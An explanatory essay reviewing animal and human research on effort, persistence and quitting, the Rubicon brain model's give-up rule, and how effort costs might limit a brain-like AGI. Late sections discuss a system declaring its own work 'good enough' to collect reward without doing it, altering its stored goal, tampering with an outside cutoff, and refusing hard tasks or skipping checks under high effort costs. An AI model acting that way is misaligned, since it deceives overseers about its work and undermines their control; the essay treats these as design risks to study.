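The group that had earned more for effort chose an average difficulty of 3.10, compared with 2.87 for the other group. This difference was statistically significant only after Clay and colleagues adjusted for how good people thought they were at math. Five online experiments with 1,457 people based payment on difficulty alone. The difference was significant in only two of the five, including the largest, but together they showed a small, reliable effect of 0.22 standard deviations.

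The people who chose harder problems also made an effort to solve them. At any given difficulty, they solved as many problems as the other group. But Clay and colleagues acknowledge that people might have learned to associate reward with difficult tasks rather than with effort, and kept choosing difficult tasks out of something like habit. The training lasted only about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the experiments do not show how long the effect lasts.

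Choosing effort is also different from enjoying it. Kraus and colleagues looked for facial signs of pleasure in 194 people before, during and after demanding mental work, and report that cognitive challenges triggered pleasure-related responses. A person could still seek out effort as a cue for reward without liking it.

Another attempt to teach people to value effort had less success. *An experimental manipulation of the value of effort* (2024), which Inzlicht co-wrote, found only limited evidence that people who had earned rewards for choosing harder tasks kept choosing them once the rewards stopped, and mixed evidence that this preference carried over to an unrelated task. Experience can probably make people somewhat more willing to exert effort, but brief training has a small and unreliable effect.

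Clay and colleagues suggest that people may also learn to dislike effort. Hard tasks are more likely to end in failure, so if rewards depend on success, effort is often followed by disappointment. Effort could then become a secondary punisher, and people would avoid it even when it would lead to a reward.

### Learning that effort makes no difference

Learned helplessness is the opposite of learned industriousness. In a 1967 experiment, Martin Seligman and Steven Maier gave some dogs electric shocks that they could stop by pressing a panel. Other dogs received the same shocks but could not stop them. The experimenters later put the dogs in a box where they could escape shocks by jumping over a barrier. Most of the dogs that had been able to stop the earlier shocks learned to jump, but many of the others did not.

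Both groups had received equally long shocks, so pain or exhaustion alone does not explain the difference. Seligman and Maier concluded that the helpless dogs had learned that nothing they did mattered. In 2016 they revised this account in light of brain research, arguing that passivity is the default reaction to prolonged bad events and that animals learn to overcome it when they find that they have control.

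On either account, the dogs could have become helpless without finding jumping more effortful. In the formula from Verguts and colleagues, effort is worthwhile only because it raises the chance of success. An agent that expects the same outcome whatever it does should make no effort, however low c is.

This also complicates the results from Clay and colleagues. Their comparison group received random payments, so it may have learned that effort made no difference. The study had no group that did the letter task for a fixed payment, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from one group learning to value effort and how much from the other learning not to bother.

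### Dopamine and learning from effort

Effort can also affect how people learn about rewards. In *Dopamine D2-receptor blockade in humans disrupts the effect of effort on learning*, Jarvis, Obawede and colleagues (2026) gave 23 healthy adults 800 milligrams of the D2 blocker sulpiride and 19 others a placebo. Participants made 300 choices between two pictures. They chose one picture with a light squeeze of at least 5 percent of their maximum force, and the other with a harder squeeze of at least 44 percent. Each picture gave a reward with a probability of either 70 or 30 percent, and these probabilities changed without warning, so people had to keep learning which picture was better.

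In the placebo group, people learned more from a win and less from a loss after squeezing harder. With values close to the group's averages, the model that fitted their choices best gives these learning rates:

| Squeeze | Learning rate after a win | Learning rate after a loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5 percent of maximum | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| 44 percent of maximum | 0.92 | 0.83 |

After working hard, a person therefore raises their estimate of that picture a little more when they win and lowers it a little less when they get nothing. Both changes favor the harder option, which resembles effort justification. They were largest in the people most averse to effort. In simulations, the changes made learners who strongly disliked effort more accurate, because they partly offset these learners' tendency to avoid the harder picture even when it was the better one.

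In the model that best fitted the sulpiride group, people still learned more from wins than from losses, but the difference did not depend on how hard they had squeezed. The sulpiride group also chose the better picture about 4 percentage points less often than the placebo group.

The evidence has some weaknesses. Jarvis and colleagues planned to test everyone on both sulpiride and placebo, but they analyzed only the first session because people changed their strategies in the second, so the comparison is between two small groups of different people. Different models fit the two groups best, but this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of how much effort affected learning in each group.

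Sulpiride did not measurably change how hard people squeezed or how often they chose the easier picture. The drug seems to have affected what people learned from their work without making them less willing to do it. Over a longer period, this could change their choices too, since people who no longer give extra credit to rewards they worked hard for would have less reason to return to the harder option. A single-session experiment that measured only force and willingness to work would have found no effect of the drug.

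## What makes an animal stop pursuing a goal it has started on?

People and other animals often stick with a goal they would not choose if they were starting again. Someone may stay in a slow queue, for example, while the one beside it moves faster. *The adaptive value of stubborn goals* (Holton, Niv and O'Reilly, 2025) describes an experiment in which adults and children chose between two goals to pursue later. When they learned the costs only after choosing, they tended to keep the goal they had picked, even though they had not yet put any time or work into it.

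This result limits how much sunk costs can explain, because the people in this experiment had nothing to lose yet. A sunk cost is time, money or effort that an agent has already spent and cannot get back, so it should not affect what the agent does next. People may still carry on with a failing project because losses affect them more than equal gains.

Time already spent also seems to affect whether an animal gives up. In *Sensitivity to "sunk costs" in mice, rats, and humans* (2018), Sweis and colleagues gave mice and rats a limited time to collect food from several feeding sites, where the pitch of a tone indicated how long the next pellet would take. People did a similar task, waiting for videos to download. All three species could accept a wait and still leave before it ended. With the same time left to wait, they were more likely to stay if they had already waited longer. Time spent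 deciding whether to accept did not have this effect, which suggests that a different process operates once an animal has accepted.

Ott, Masset and colleagues objected in *Apparent sunk cost effect in rational agents* (2022) that the animals still waiting are a selected group, because those that want the food less are more likely to have left. Suppose a rat makes 200 visits to a feeding site. On half of them it badly wants the food and always waits, and on the other half it is less interested and has a 50 percent chance of leaving in any 10-second period. If the wait is 10 seconds, the rat stays to the end on 150 visits, or 75 percent. If the wait is 20 seconds, it is still there after 10 seconds on 150 visits, and it stays for the remaining 10 seconds on 125 of these, or 83 percent. The rat seems more committed after waiting, although the time it has spent has no effect on its decision.

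Better evidence of commitment comes from an earlier experiment by Holton and others, in which people made gradual progress toward a goal while its value and the values of the alternatives changed independently. People gave up more readily when the value of their own goal fell than when the value of an alternative rose by the same amount. If they had only been comparing the value of the goal with the values of the alternatives, the two changes should have had the same effect. They also paid less attention to the alternatives as they went on.

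### Why stubbornness might help

Holton and colleagues argue that staying with a goal saves mental effort. Someone who decides in the morning to make lasagna can ignore other recipes while shopping, and a housemate can buy the pasta without checking whether the plan has changed.

A settled goal may also help a person resist temptation. Suppose people value a reward R that is D hours away at R/(1 + D). A home-cooked dinner has R = 10 but will be ready an hour later than a take-out meal with R = 6. Four hours before the take-out would be ready, the dinner is worth 10/6, or about 1.7, and the take-out 6/5, or 1.2. At the restaurant door, when the take-out is ready, it is worth 6 and the dinner only 5. A person who decides again at the door will buy the take-out, so they get the dinner they preferred earlier only if they keep to the plan.

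Goals can also be motivating in themselves. A child may work hard to finish a tower of blocks and then knock it over, and adults who play football for the exercise spend the game trying to score. Working toward a concrete target can be easier than working toward something abstract like health, but people may then keep pursuing the target after it stops serving the original purpose.

These benefits are plausible, but people who overcommit usually earn less in laboratory tasks. Holton and colleagues leave open whether people become more committed when commitment is more useful.

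An agent that never reconsidered its goals would be stuck with failing ones. Holton and colleagues suggest that people compare their current goal with a threshold, such as their long-run average reward or the progress they expected to make, without constantly reviewing the alternatives. The berry-picking bird in the marginal value theorem uses this kind of rule. The decision to stop can also go wrong independently of the decision to start. In one experiment that Holton and colleagues cite, more apathetic people persisted too long with a sequence of actions, although apathy is usually associated with too little persistence.

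Perseverance means continuing despite costs or setbacks while the goal is still worth pursuing, whereas perseveration means repeating a response after it has stopped being the right one. *Is there an inhibitory-response-control system in the rat?* describes perseverative errors, in which an animal should switch to a new action but keeps choosing the old one. Experimenters cannot tell the two apart by counting lever presses, which is why the results from rats on amphetamine were hard to interpret. They have to change the task so that the old response no longer earns a reward.

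### The lateral habenula

The lateral habenula is a small brain region that can suppress dopamine neurons, and many of its cells fire briefly when an expected reward does not arrive. *Tonic activity in lateral habenula neurons promotes disengagement from reward-seeking behavior* (Sleezer, Post and colleagues, 2021) looked for slower changes in habenula activity when mice gave up. The mice poked their noses into a port on one side of a box to get water on the other side. A poke brought 10 microliters of water 60 percent of the time, 20 microliters 20 percent of the time, and nothing the remaining 20 percent. Seven mice had a protein in their habenula neurons that glowed more brightly when the neurons were active, and three control mice had a protein that did not respond to activity.

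Toward the end of the 30-minute sessions, the mice began to take long breaks. Habenula activity began to rise about ten trials before they disengaged and stayed high until they went back to work, although Medical Xpress' *Study finds tiny brain area controls work for rewards* (2022) implies that it simply marked the moment they quit. The mice had probably drunk enough, since they were more likely to stop after a reward than after a missed one. They also moved about as fast when they were less engaged (5.0 centimeters per second, compared with 5.6), which is evidence against physical fatigue.

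In a second version of the task, five-minute periods with and without rewards alternated. Habenula activity in six mice was again high when they stopped working, including when they stopped because poking brought nothing. Running out of rewards is unpleasant, unlike having had enough to drink, so Sleezer and colleagues conclude that the habenula acts as a general brake on reward seeking. They found no matching slow change in the dopamine neurons of the ventral tegmental area.

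To test whether the habenula makes mice stop working, researchers used light to inhibit it in five mice and shone the same light into five control mice. Inhibition after a mouse had resumed working delayed stopping, so the mouse completed more trials before its next two-minute break. Inhibition during a break did not make the mouse resume sooner. When poking never brought water, inhibition did not delay stopping or make the mice resume sooner. With only five mice per group, however, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect.

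Inactivating the habenula can still make animals less flexible. *The lateral habenula as a link between negative outcomes and adaptive strategy switching* (2026) reports that rats with an inactivated habenula were worse at adopting a new strategy when the rules for earning rewards changed, although they could still use one they had already adopted. Sleezer's mice had only one way to earn water, so they could quit but could not switch strategies.

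Some habenula cells may signal how far a reward falls short of what an animal expected. In a study published in May 2026, Kana Suzuki, Emily Sylwestrak and colleagues recorded habenula neurons that produce a signaling molecule called tachykinin 1 while mice poked a port for sugar water. The neurons' activity rose in proportion to the shortfall, but they responded only weakly to an unpleasant puff of air. The Neuroscience News headline *Brain's Internal Disappointment Meter Forces Behavioral Change* overstates the finding, because the researchers recorded these cells but did not alter their activity. The cells could help explain why mice stop when expected rewards don't arrive, but probably not why they stop when they have had enough.

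*Multidimensional profiling of heterogeneous lateral habenula subpopulations reveals distinct responses* (Corniquel, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) compared two other groups of habenula cells in mice, which differed in how they responded to value, prediction errors and the direction of movement. One group sent most of its raphe fibers to the dorsal raphe nucleus and the other to the median raphe nucleus, two brainstem regions that release serotonin. An experiment that inhibits the whole habenula therefore changes several signals at once.

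### Three cell types in the median raphe

In *A subcortical switchboard for perseverative, exploratory and disengaged states*, Ahmadlou, Shirazi and colleagues (2025) separately altered the three main cell types of the median raphe. About 60 percent of its neurons release GABA, about 25 percent glutamate, and 5 to 10 percent serotonin.

The experimenters put mice in a box with 20 small, unfamiliar objects for two minutes. A statistical model sorted each mouse's behavior into three states: staying with one or a few objects, moving quickly between objects, and ignoring them. Control mice spent about a third of their time in each state. The experimenters then used light to activate or suppress one cell type at a time, in groups of four to eight mice. They also tested the effects of activating or suppressing these cells in tasks that mice had learned.

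| Change | Effect with unfamiliar objects | Effect in a learned task |
|---|---|---|
| GABA neurons suppressed | Stayed much longer with one or a few objects | Kept entering a maze arm that no longer held food |
| Glutamate neurons activated | Moved between objects more often | Entered the arm without food more often |
| Serotonin neurons suppressed | Spent more time ignoring the objects | Completed fewer trials for water |

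The opposite changes in neuron activity did not simply produce the opposite effects. Suppressing the glutamate neurons did not reduce exploration, and activating the serotonin neurons did not make mice more engaged. Activating the GABA neurons shortened the time mice spent with each object but did not significantly change how long they stayed in each state.

Suppressing the GABA neurons made mice persist with one option, which was useful in one task (perseverance) but not in another (perseveration). When one of three ports gave water more often than the others, the mice kept using it and stopped trying the other two. In a maze where the food had moved to the other arm, they went back to the empty arm more than control mice did.

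Ahmadlou and colleagues also found a route by which the habenula could make animals stop. Stimulating its fibers in the median raphe made mice ignore the objects for longer and complete fewer trials for water. The stimulation strongly affected neurons in the median raphe but not in the ventral tegmental area, which fits Sleezer's finding that dopamine neurons there showed no slow change when mice disengaged. Stimulation also weakened the serotonin neurons' response to new objects, probably by exciting some of the GABA neurons. But silencing these fibers did not change how long mice spent in each state, so the fibers may not explain why Sleezer's mice did extra work when the whole habenula was inhibited.

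### Cost, expectation or engagement?

These experiments suggest that a single quantity, such as an effort cost, may not control persistence. A mouse that abandons an object can explore others or do nothing, and we could not predict which from a rise in its effort cost. Serotonin does not seem to be a single measure of persistence either. Suppressing serotonin neurons in the median raphe made mice disengage. But disrupting the dorsal raphe made it harder for monkeys to leave a highly motivated state when rewards became scarcer, according to *Serotonin Modulates Motivation State Transitions by Gating Internal Contextual Representations*, a 2026 conference poster.

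Separate cell types could still feed into one comparison. An animal might stay with a goal as long as the goal's value, minus the effort cost, exceeds the value of doing something else. One cell type could raise the value of the current goal and another the value of exploring. The ACC, which González and colleagues think keeps animals on their goals, sends fibers to the median raphe and could contribute to such a comparison. In the Rubicon model, described in the next section, the habenula also helps determine when to give up.

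Some of the changes in the median raphe seem to affect reward more than effort. Mice repeatedly poked a port that suppressed their own GABA neurons, so they evidently found the suppression rewarding. During suppression they also picked up an object coated with a chemical from fox urine, which untreated mice never did. But mice avoided stimulation of the habenula's fibers, and after four days of intermittent stimulation they had a weaker preference for sugar water.

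The habenula could also change what an animal expects to gain. The title of *Electrical Stimulation of the Primate Lateral Habenula Suppresses Saccadic Eye Movement through a Learning Mechanism* attributes the suppression of monkeys' eye movements to learning rather than to an immediate block on movement. If inhibiting the habenula had made Sleezer's mice expect more water, they might also have kept trying longer when none came. They did not, but the groups were small, so this is weak evidence against a change in expectation.

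A third possibility is that the animal becomes less engaged in general. *Ventral pallidum efferent pathways via mediodorsal thalamus and lateral habenula* cites an experiment in which inhibiting certain neurons that project to the habenula made rats do less to gain rewards and also do less in unpleasant situations. A fall in the value of food would not explain both effects. Zebrafish larvae also change broadly when they give up. In *Astrocyte-induced internal state transitions reshape brainwide sensory, integrative, and motor computations* (2026), experimenters used virtual reality to make swimming futile, and the fish became passive for a while. Their neurons responded less to what they saw, and they needed to see more movement around them before they swam again.

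Neither Sleezer and colleagues nor Ahmadlou and colleagues varied how much work a reward required. If inhibiting the habenula lowers the effort cost of each poke, it should prolong work most when each drop of water requires many pokes. Similarly, dopamine depletion reduced lever pressing most when each pellet required many presses.

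## How does a model built on PVLV decide when to give up?

The Rubicon model is a computer simulation of how a brain chooses, pursues and abandons goals. It calculates the probability of giving up from costs, expectations and progress. Randall O'Reilly and colleagues built it on PVLV (Primary Value, Learned Value), their model of how brief dopamine signals arise. In *PVLV* (2007), O'Reilly, Frank and colleagues proposed that model as an alternative to temporal-difference learning, which compares its prediction at each moment with its prediction at the next.

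Dopamine neurons fire a burst when an animal gets an unexpected reward. Once a tone reliably comes before the reward, they fire at the tone instead, and if the reward then fails to arrive, they briefly pause. In PVLV, different parts of the brain drive these responses. The learned value system, mainly the amygdala, learns which cues predict reward and drives the burst at the tone. The primary value system, mainly the nucleus accumbens, learns to predict the reward itself and cancels the burst the reward would otherwise cause. If a reward is worth 1 and the accumbens predicts 0.7, dopamine rises by only 0.3.

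A missing reward is harder to explain than one that arrives. An animal can taste food when it comes, but nothing marks the moment when it fails to come. The animal can be disappointed only if it has kept expecting the food and at some point concludes that it isn't coming. In PVLV, the lateral habenula causes the resulting pause in dopamine. In Rubicon, concluding that the food isn't coming is a decision to give up. On this view, a dog waiting for food after a bell is pursuing a goal, even though it only has to wait.

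### From a cue to a commitment

The name refers to the Rubicon, the river Julius Caesar crossed when he committed himself to civil war. The psychologists Heckhausen and Gollwitzer proposed the original theory in 1987, and O'Reilly, Hazy and colleagues developed a version based on the brain in *Goal-Driven Cognition in the Brain* (2014). An agent compares costs and benefits cautiously while choosing a goal, then gives more weight to finishing once it has committed.

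Computational Cognitive Neuroscience's *Rubicon*, part of an online textbook about the project, uses this difference to explain procrastination. Failing at a goal is unpleasant, so people hesitate to start their taxes, and then find them easier than they expected. Commitment also helps an agent learn, because someone who fails after a half-hearted attempt can't tell whether the plan was bad or they didn't try hard enough.

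Suppose a hungry simulated rodent looks down one arm of a maze and sees a cue it has learned to associate with food. Its amygdala makes that association, and its orbitofrontal cortex represents the food as the expected outcome. The infralimbic cortex represents how good that outcome would be, and the ACC estimates the time and effort needed to get it. The prelimbic cortex combines benefit and cost into an overall utility, while another frontal area represents a plan of action. These areas influence one another until they settle on a consistent proposal, and they can consider only one proposal at a time.

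The basal ganglia, which include the accumbens, then accept or reject the proposal. Some of their neurons promote going ahead (Go) and others suppress it (No), and dopamine has trained both on the results of earlier choices. If Go activity exceeds No activity by enough, the basal ganglia stop inhibiting part of the thalamus, which locks the proposal into the frontal areas. The rodent, now committed to the goal, walks down the arm, responds less to new cues, and compares its progress with the benefit and cost it estimated at the start.

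If the rodent reaches the food, a burst of dopamine makes it more likely to make the same choice again. If it gives up, dopamine dips, and it learns to expect less from that cue. According to *Rubicon Goal-Driven Motivated Behavior Model*, the project's technical description, the dip should reflect the wasted effort as well as the missing food.

The ACC part of the model learns to predict costs, but the programmers decide what counts as a cost. They build in signals for elapsed time and energy use, which stand in for signals from the brainstem. In the maze simulation, these are two counters. One goes up with every step, and the other goes up by the effort the programmers have assigned to that step. The ACC learns to predict both from moment to moment, and also their totals for the whole pursuit. If the programmers doubled the effort of walking down an arm, the ACC would learn to predict a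 higher total.

Learning also partly determines how much a predicted cost discourages the rodent from choosing an arm, because the basal ganglia learn from dopamine what the ACC's predictions mean for reward. But the decision to give up uses a fixed formula. Both counters restart when the rodent commits to a new goal, so an agent that did a long job as a series of short goals would begin each one with no accumulated cost.

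### The rule for giving up

The probability of giving up is

P(give up) = 1 / (1 + Wcontinue / Wgiveup)

where Wgiveup is the total weight of the reasons to give up and Wcontinue is the total weight of the reasons to continue. If the two are equal, the probability is one half. Three terms contribute to each total:

| Term | Contribution to Wgiveup | Contribution to Wcontinue |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | U × cost | U × benefit |
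| Timing | T × S × (1 − V) | T × (1 − S) × V |
| Progress | −Q × progress | Q × progress |

U, T and Q set how much each term matters. The utility term compares the cost so far with the benefit the agent still expects to get at the end.

The timing term depends on when the reward usually comes. The accumbens predicts reward most strongly around that time, and S is the sum of its predictions during the pursuit, on a scale from 0 to 1. V measures how much S has changed recently. If S is high and V is low, the usual time has probably passed without a reward, which is a reason to give up. The term matters much less while S is still changing. For example, when T is 1, S is 0.8 and V is 0.9, the term contributes only 0.08 to giving up and 0.18 to continuing.

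Progress is how fast the estimated distance to the goal has been shrinking. It can justify continuing after the usual time has passed. If the agent is moving away from the goal, progress is negative and makes giving up more likely, even if the agent is taking a sensible detour.

For example, an agent might have all three weights set to 1, expect a benefit of 1 and have accumulated a cost of 0.5. S is 0.8, V is 0.1 and progress is 0.3.

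| Term | Giving up | Continuing |
|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0.5 | 1 |
| Timing | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
| Progress | −0.3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 0.92 | 1.32 |

The probability of giving up is 1 / (1 + 1.32/0.92), or about 0.41. With no progress, it rises to 1 / (1 + 1.02/1.22), or about 0.54. If the agent were moving away from the goal as fast as it approached it in the first case, the probability would be about 0.68.

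With the utility term alone, U cancels:

U × cost / (U × cost + U × benefit) = cost / (cost + benefit)

In the example this is one third, whatever the value of U. Raising U therefore makes cost and benefit both matter more relative to timing and progress, but not relative to each other. If U were 10 in the example with progress, the probability of giving up would fall from 0.41 to 0.34, because the benefit is larger than the cost. To make the agent give up sooner because of effort, a programmer would have to increase the cost.

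*Rubicon Goal-Driven Motivated Behavior Model* describes U as usually large, but the defaults in a published version of the code are 1 for utility, 2 for timing and 1 for progress. With those defaults, the agent in the example has a probability of about 0.55 of giving up even though it is making progress. The code also uses a minimum of 0.2 for both cost and benefit, so that the utility term is neutral at the start of a pursuit, when there may be little to compare.

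By default, the agent never gives up while its probability of giving up is below 0.5. This threshold matters because the agent can reconsider at every step. Without it, an agent with a constant probability of 0.41 would have only about a 20 percent chance of getting through the next three steps. When the goal is to explore something new, the agent also gives up if it reaches a maximum effort without finding a reward.

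### What the rule leaves out

The utility term uses the cost the agent has already accumulated, not the cost of finishing. Suppose an agent has accumulated a cost of 0.9 in pursuit of a benefit of 0.6, and finishing would add only 0.05. It should finish, because giving up would not recover the 0.9. But the utility term alone gives it a 60 percent chance of giving up. Progress of 0.3 would lower this to 40 percent, so the other terms can correct the mistake, but they won't always.

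Counting past costs makes some sense, since a pursuit that has taken more work than expected may also need more work than expected to finish. But its effect is the opposite of the sunk cost effect that Sweis and colleagues reported and Ott and colleagues dispute. *Rubicon Goal-Driven Motivated Behavior Model* also describes a general bias against giving up, because an agent that gives up has to accept its accumulated costs as disappointment. The formula has no term for that disappointment, so any such bias must come from the threshold or the values of the other terms.

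The rule also has no term for what else the agent could be doing. The technical description relates its utility term to the marginal value theorem, in which a bird leaves a bush sooner when it can do better elsewhere, but Rubicon's time counter rises at the same rate however good the alternatives are. This partly fits the earlier experiment by Holton and others, in which people gave alternatives less weight than their own goal but did not ignore them completely. The developers suggest that a future version could use one brain hemisphere to track the best alternative while the other pursues the current goal.

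### Choosing between arms of a maze

The project tested the model's choices in a simulated maze with six arms, each marked by a different cue. The arms formed two groups that offered the same three kinds of reward. In each comparison, one group was worse in only one way, with rewards that were less likely, smaller or harder to reach. *Rubicon Choose Results* (2024), which presents its findings as first-pass notes, describes 25 runs for each condition.

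The model learned to predict the greater effort in the costly arms and chose them less often, but only when the difference in effort was large. The reason is that the model compresses effort costs. The code uses a formula of this form:

compressed cost = 1 − 1 / (1 + gain × raw cost)

Each additional unit of work adds less to the compressed cost than the one before. With a gain of 1, increasing the raw cost from 1 to 2 raises the compressed cost from 0.5 to 0.67, but increasing it from 8 to 9 raises the compressed cost only from 0.89 to 0.90. In the squared formula from the first section, each additional unit of effort adds more cost than the one before, although that formula describes how hard people squeeze, not how much work they have done so far.

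Compression could also limit how far costs can raise the probability of giving up. If the give-up rule uses compressed costs, the cost can never exceed 1. For a benefit of 0.8, the utility term alone could then never raise that probability above 1/(1 + 0.8), or about 0.56, no matter how much work the agent had done.

Making the reward less reliable had a stronger effect than making it harder to reach. When one group of arms delivered its reward only 80 percent of the time, the model clearly preferred the other group. Each missing reward trained a part of the amygdala that opposes the original association between cue and reward. Smaller rewards also changed the model's choices, but this effect weakened as the model came to expect them.

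The effort comparison is simpler than the barrier maze used with rats. The costly arms held no extra reward, so the model only had to prefer an easy route to a hard one. *armaze* (2025), the documentation for the simulated maze, describes another setup in which the costlier arms hold more reward, which would be a closer match. The published comparisons also measured which arms the model chose, not how long it kept going. The model has to give up when a reward fails to arrive, so the reliability test depended partly on the give-up rule, but it did not test whether a higher effort cost makes the model quit sooner.

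*choose* (2025), the documentation for the simulation, describes a hand-written "instinct" that controls some of the rodent's behavior in the maze at first. It turns the rodent until it sees a cue matching its current need, then moves it forward and makes it eat. The motor cortex gradually learns to do the same. The model is sensitive to its settings. If the cells that store a goal excite one another too weakly, the rodent loses its goal, and if they excite one another too strongly, the cells become active before the rodent has committed to a goal.

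### How well does the model match the brain?

The ACC seems to be one of the weaker matches, since losing a region that only predicts costs should make rats climb more, but rats that lose the ACC climb less. The model might still reproduce this, because the ACC is also one of the areas that store the current goal. Damage could make the simulated rodent lose its goal partway, like the rats that put their paws on the ramp and backed away. Removing the ACC from the simulation would show which effect is stronger.

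The model has a similar problem with the prelimbic and infralimbic areas. In the model, they represent the benefit of a goal and its overall utility, so losing them should disrupt choices that weigh costs against benefits. But rats that lost both areas kept climbing the barrier.

The role of the accumbens has better support, since losing dopamine there often makes rats choose food that takes less work. Dopamine also makes the model's Go neurons more active, so blocking it should immediately make the model less likely to commit to a goal, without any new learning. Goals that take the most effort would drop out first because they start with the weakest support for Go. This could explain why the D1 blocker changed the choices of Bardgett's rats so quickly.

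Giving the habenula the final decision is plausible but probably too simple. Sleezer and colleagues delayed disengagement in mice by inhibiting the habenula, but Corniquel and colleagues found groups of habenula cells that respond differently, which makes a single give-up signal less likely. Other regions may also help decide when to stop. Sutlief and colleagues, in *Accumulation of neural state transitions in dorsomedial striatum predicts patch foraging decisions* (2026), studied mice deciding when to leave a dwindling source of water or food, and linked the decision to activity in part of the upper striatum. Each reward restarted the animals' timing, similar to how Rubicon's counters restart after a goal, but the total time they had spent at the source also mattered.

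The published version of the code has variables for norepinephrine and serotonin, two chemical messengers that may affect persistence, but the model does not yet use them. *Computational Cognitive Neuroscience* cites evidence that norepinephrine affects whether an animal perseveres or gives up. Suppressing serotonin neurons in the median raphe made mice disengage.

### What remains unfinished

The developers have working simulations of conditioning and of choice in the maze, but they also list many faults. In the technical description, the dopamine dip and the acetylcholine signal that should accompany it are out of step when the model gives up. In one simulation, the learning that should cancel an outdated expectation of reward is too weak, and extra trials are needed to give the model time to give up. *choose* and an earlier version of the same documentation, *choose* (2024), both say that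 the model does not discount rewards properly, which bears directly on effort. The latest version of the software no longer includes that simulation package, although the project's website still describes an arm-maze simulation.

Computational Cognitive Neuroscience describes the current work as a rodent-level model, to be followed by models of monkeys and then people. The developers think an artificial general intelligence would need a motivational system like this one, partly to give it the "grit" to keep working on hard problems. They also warn that confirmation bias can lead scientists to fit the evidence to their models, and invite readers to judge for themselves how well the model matches the evidence.

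Another worry arises when a system judges its own success. In the maze, the environment determines whether the rodent gets food. But people often set goals whose completion is partly a matter of opinion, such as writing a good paragraph. *Rubicon Goal-Driven Motivated Behavior Model* asks what would stop a system with such goals from declaring any result "good enough" and collecting the reward without doing the work. The paper compares this to heroin addiction, in which a person can get a powerful reward while neglecting their basic needs.

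The developers suggest two safeguards for future versions. The system could store its original goal and compare the result with it, or other people could punish the system for falling short. The developers also want every goal in those versions to lead to a reward with a biological basis, or to something that reliably predicts one, such as money or social approval. Comparing the result with a stored goal would work only if the system could not change that goal. The developers already see why it might try to, since giving up is costly and an agent may prefer to revise its plan partway through. They would allow a new plan only if its costs were not much worse than those the agent originally accepted.

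## Could designers use these costs to limit a brain-like AGI?

Designers could probably use effort costs to make a brain-like AGI less persistent, but these costs alone would not stop it from working very hard for a large enough reward. Nobody has built a brain-like AGI, so the evidence comes from animals, from models such as Rubicon, and from current language models, which work quite differently from a brain.

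Designers might control several settings:

| Setting | Intended effect | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
| Higher weight on predicted effort (k) | The AI turns down work that the reward doesn't justify | It also turns down hard tasks that people need, or skips careful checking |
| Higher average reward rate | The AI leaves an unproductive task sooner | It works faster until it leaves |
| Give-up rule that counts costs or delays more heavily | The AI quits sooner when a task goes badly | It abandons tasks that start slowly and leaves work half done |
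| Lower dopamine-like gain on reward | The AI takes on less demanding work | It may learn more slowly and care less about other rewards, including those for good behavior |
| Limit enforced from outside | The AI stops after a fixed amount of work | It may stop at a bad moment, and can't do valuable jobs that need more |

The gain on reward has the most support from animal experiments, since lowering dopamine in the nucleus accumbens makes rats choose food that takes less effort to get. If a gain g multiplies the reward, the discounting formula becomes gR − kE². Halving g then rules out the same jobs as doubling k. But a lower gain also weakens reward relative to the other things the AI weighs, such as risk. That could make the AI more cautious, unless the gain also reduces its reward for following instructions.

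The average reward rate might matter less for a machine than for a rat, which can't press a lever and groom at the same time. An AI that could run several copies of itself could start a second task without leaving the first, so it would give up little by spending time on either as long as computing power was plentiful. Designers could still set the rate artificially high, but it would no longer reflect what the AI was giving up.

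In Rubicon's give-up rule, designers would have to raise the cost itself or the weight on timing.

### Why a price is not a cap

A price makes more work less attractive, while a cap forbids work beyond a fixed amount whatever the reward. An effort cost is a price. Suppose an AI earns a reward R only if it finishes a job that takes E units of effort. With the formula from the first section, the job is worthwhile as long as

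R − kE² > 0, which means E < √(R/k)

If k is 0.25, the AI will do up to 4 units of work for a reward of 4 and up to 40 units for a reward of 400. To hold it to 4 units for a reward of 400, designers would have to raise k to 25. It would then do at most 0.4 units for a reward of 4, which would make it nearly useless when the stakes are low.

Other cost formulas restrain the AI even less. With the linear formula, R − kE, and the same k of 0.25, the limits are 16 and 1,600 units. With the hyperbolic formula, R/(1 + kE), the value never falls to zero, so any amount of work is worthwhile unless the AI has something better to do.

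The same problem affects how long an AI thinks. *Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2026) describes agents that stop searching for a better action once further planning would cost more than it gains. This limits how long each agent searches, but an agent with more to gain from planning would search for longer.

Designers could add a real bound by capping the reward for each job. If the maximum reward is 4, an AI with a k of 0.25 will never take on a job that needs more than 4 units of work. But it would then value preventing a disaster no more than any other job with the maximum reward. The cap also doesn't limit the number of jobs, so an AI that did a thousand jobs of 4 units each would do 4,000 units of work.

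Another option is a cost that rises without limit as effort approaches a ceiling. For a ceiling of 10 units, the cost could be

kE² / (1 − E/10)

With k at 0.25, the most work the AI would do is as follows.

| Reward | Cost of kE² | Cost with a ceiling of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 3.3 |
| 400 | 40 | 9.4 |
| 40,000 | 400 | 9.99 |

The AI now does nearly as much as before for a small reward and never reaches 10 units for a large one. However, it would refuse a job that needed 11 units even if the job would save lives, and designers would have to choose the ceiling before they knew what jobs would come up. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), a theoretical model of AI agents, similarly combines an effort cost with a ceiling. The cost grows with the square of effort, and the model assumes that effort can't exceed 1.

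An outside program could instead cut the AI off after a set amount of work. No reward can outweigh this cutoff, as long as the AI can't tamper with it. But it could interrupt the AI halfway through moving a company's files, which might be worse than never starting. Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, also points out that a limit enforced only after an agent exceeds it may come too late, because the agent may already have spent the money or done something irreversible. Foster would like agents to track their own budgets so that they can simplify their approach or ask for more as the budget runs low. An effort cost could encourage this, with an outside cutoff as a backup.

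### What would count as effort?

A machine has no muscles to tire, so its designers would have to decide what counts as effort. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BAGEN*, distinguish between the computation an agent uses and the resources its actions commit in the world, such as money, time or warehouse space. They measure computation mainly in tokens, the pieces of text that a language model reads and writes. If a brain-like AGI didn't use tokens, its designers could count processor time instead.

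Elapsed time is the easiest to measure, since it only takes a clock. But an AI penalized only for time could finish sooner by using more computers at once. Software can reliably count computation on machines the designers control. An electricity meter can measure those machines' energy use, but measuring the energy used for a single task is harder.

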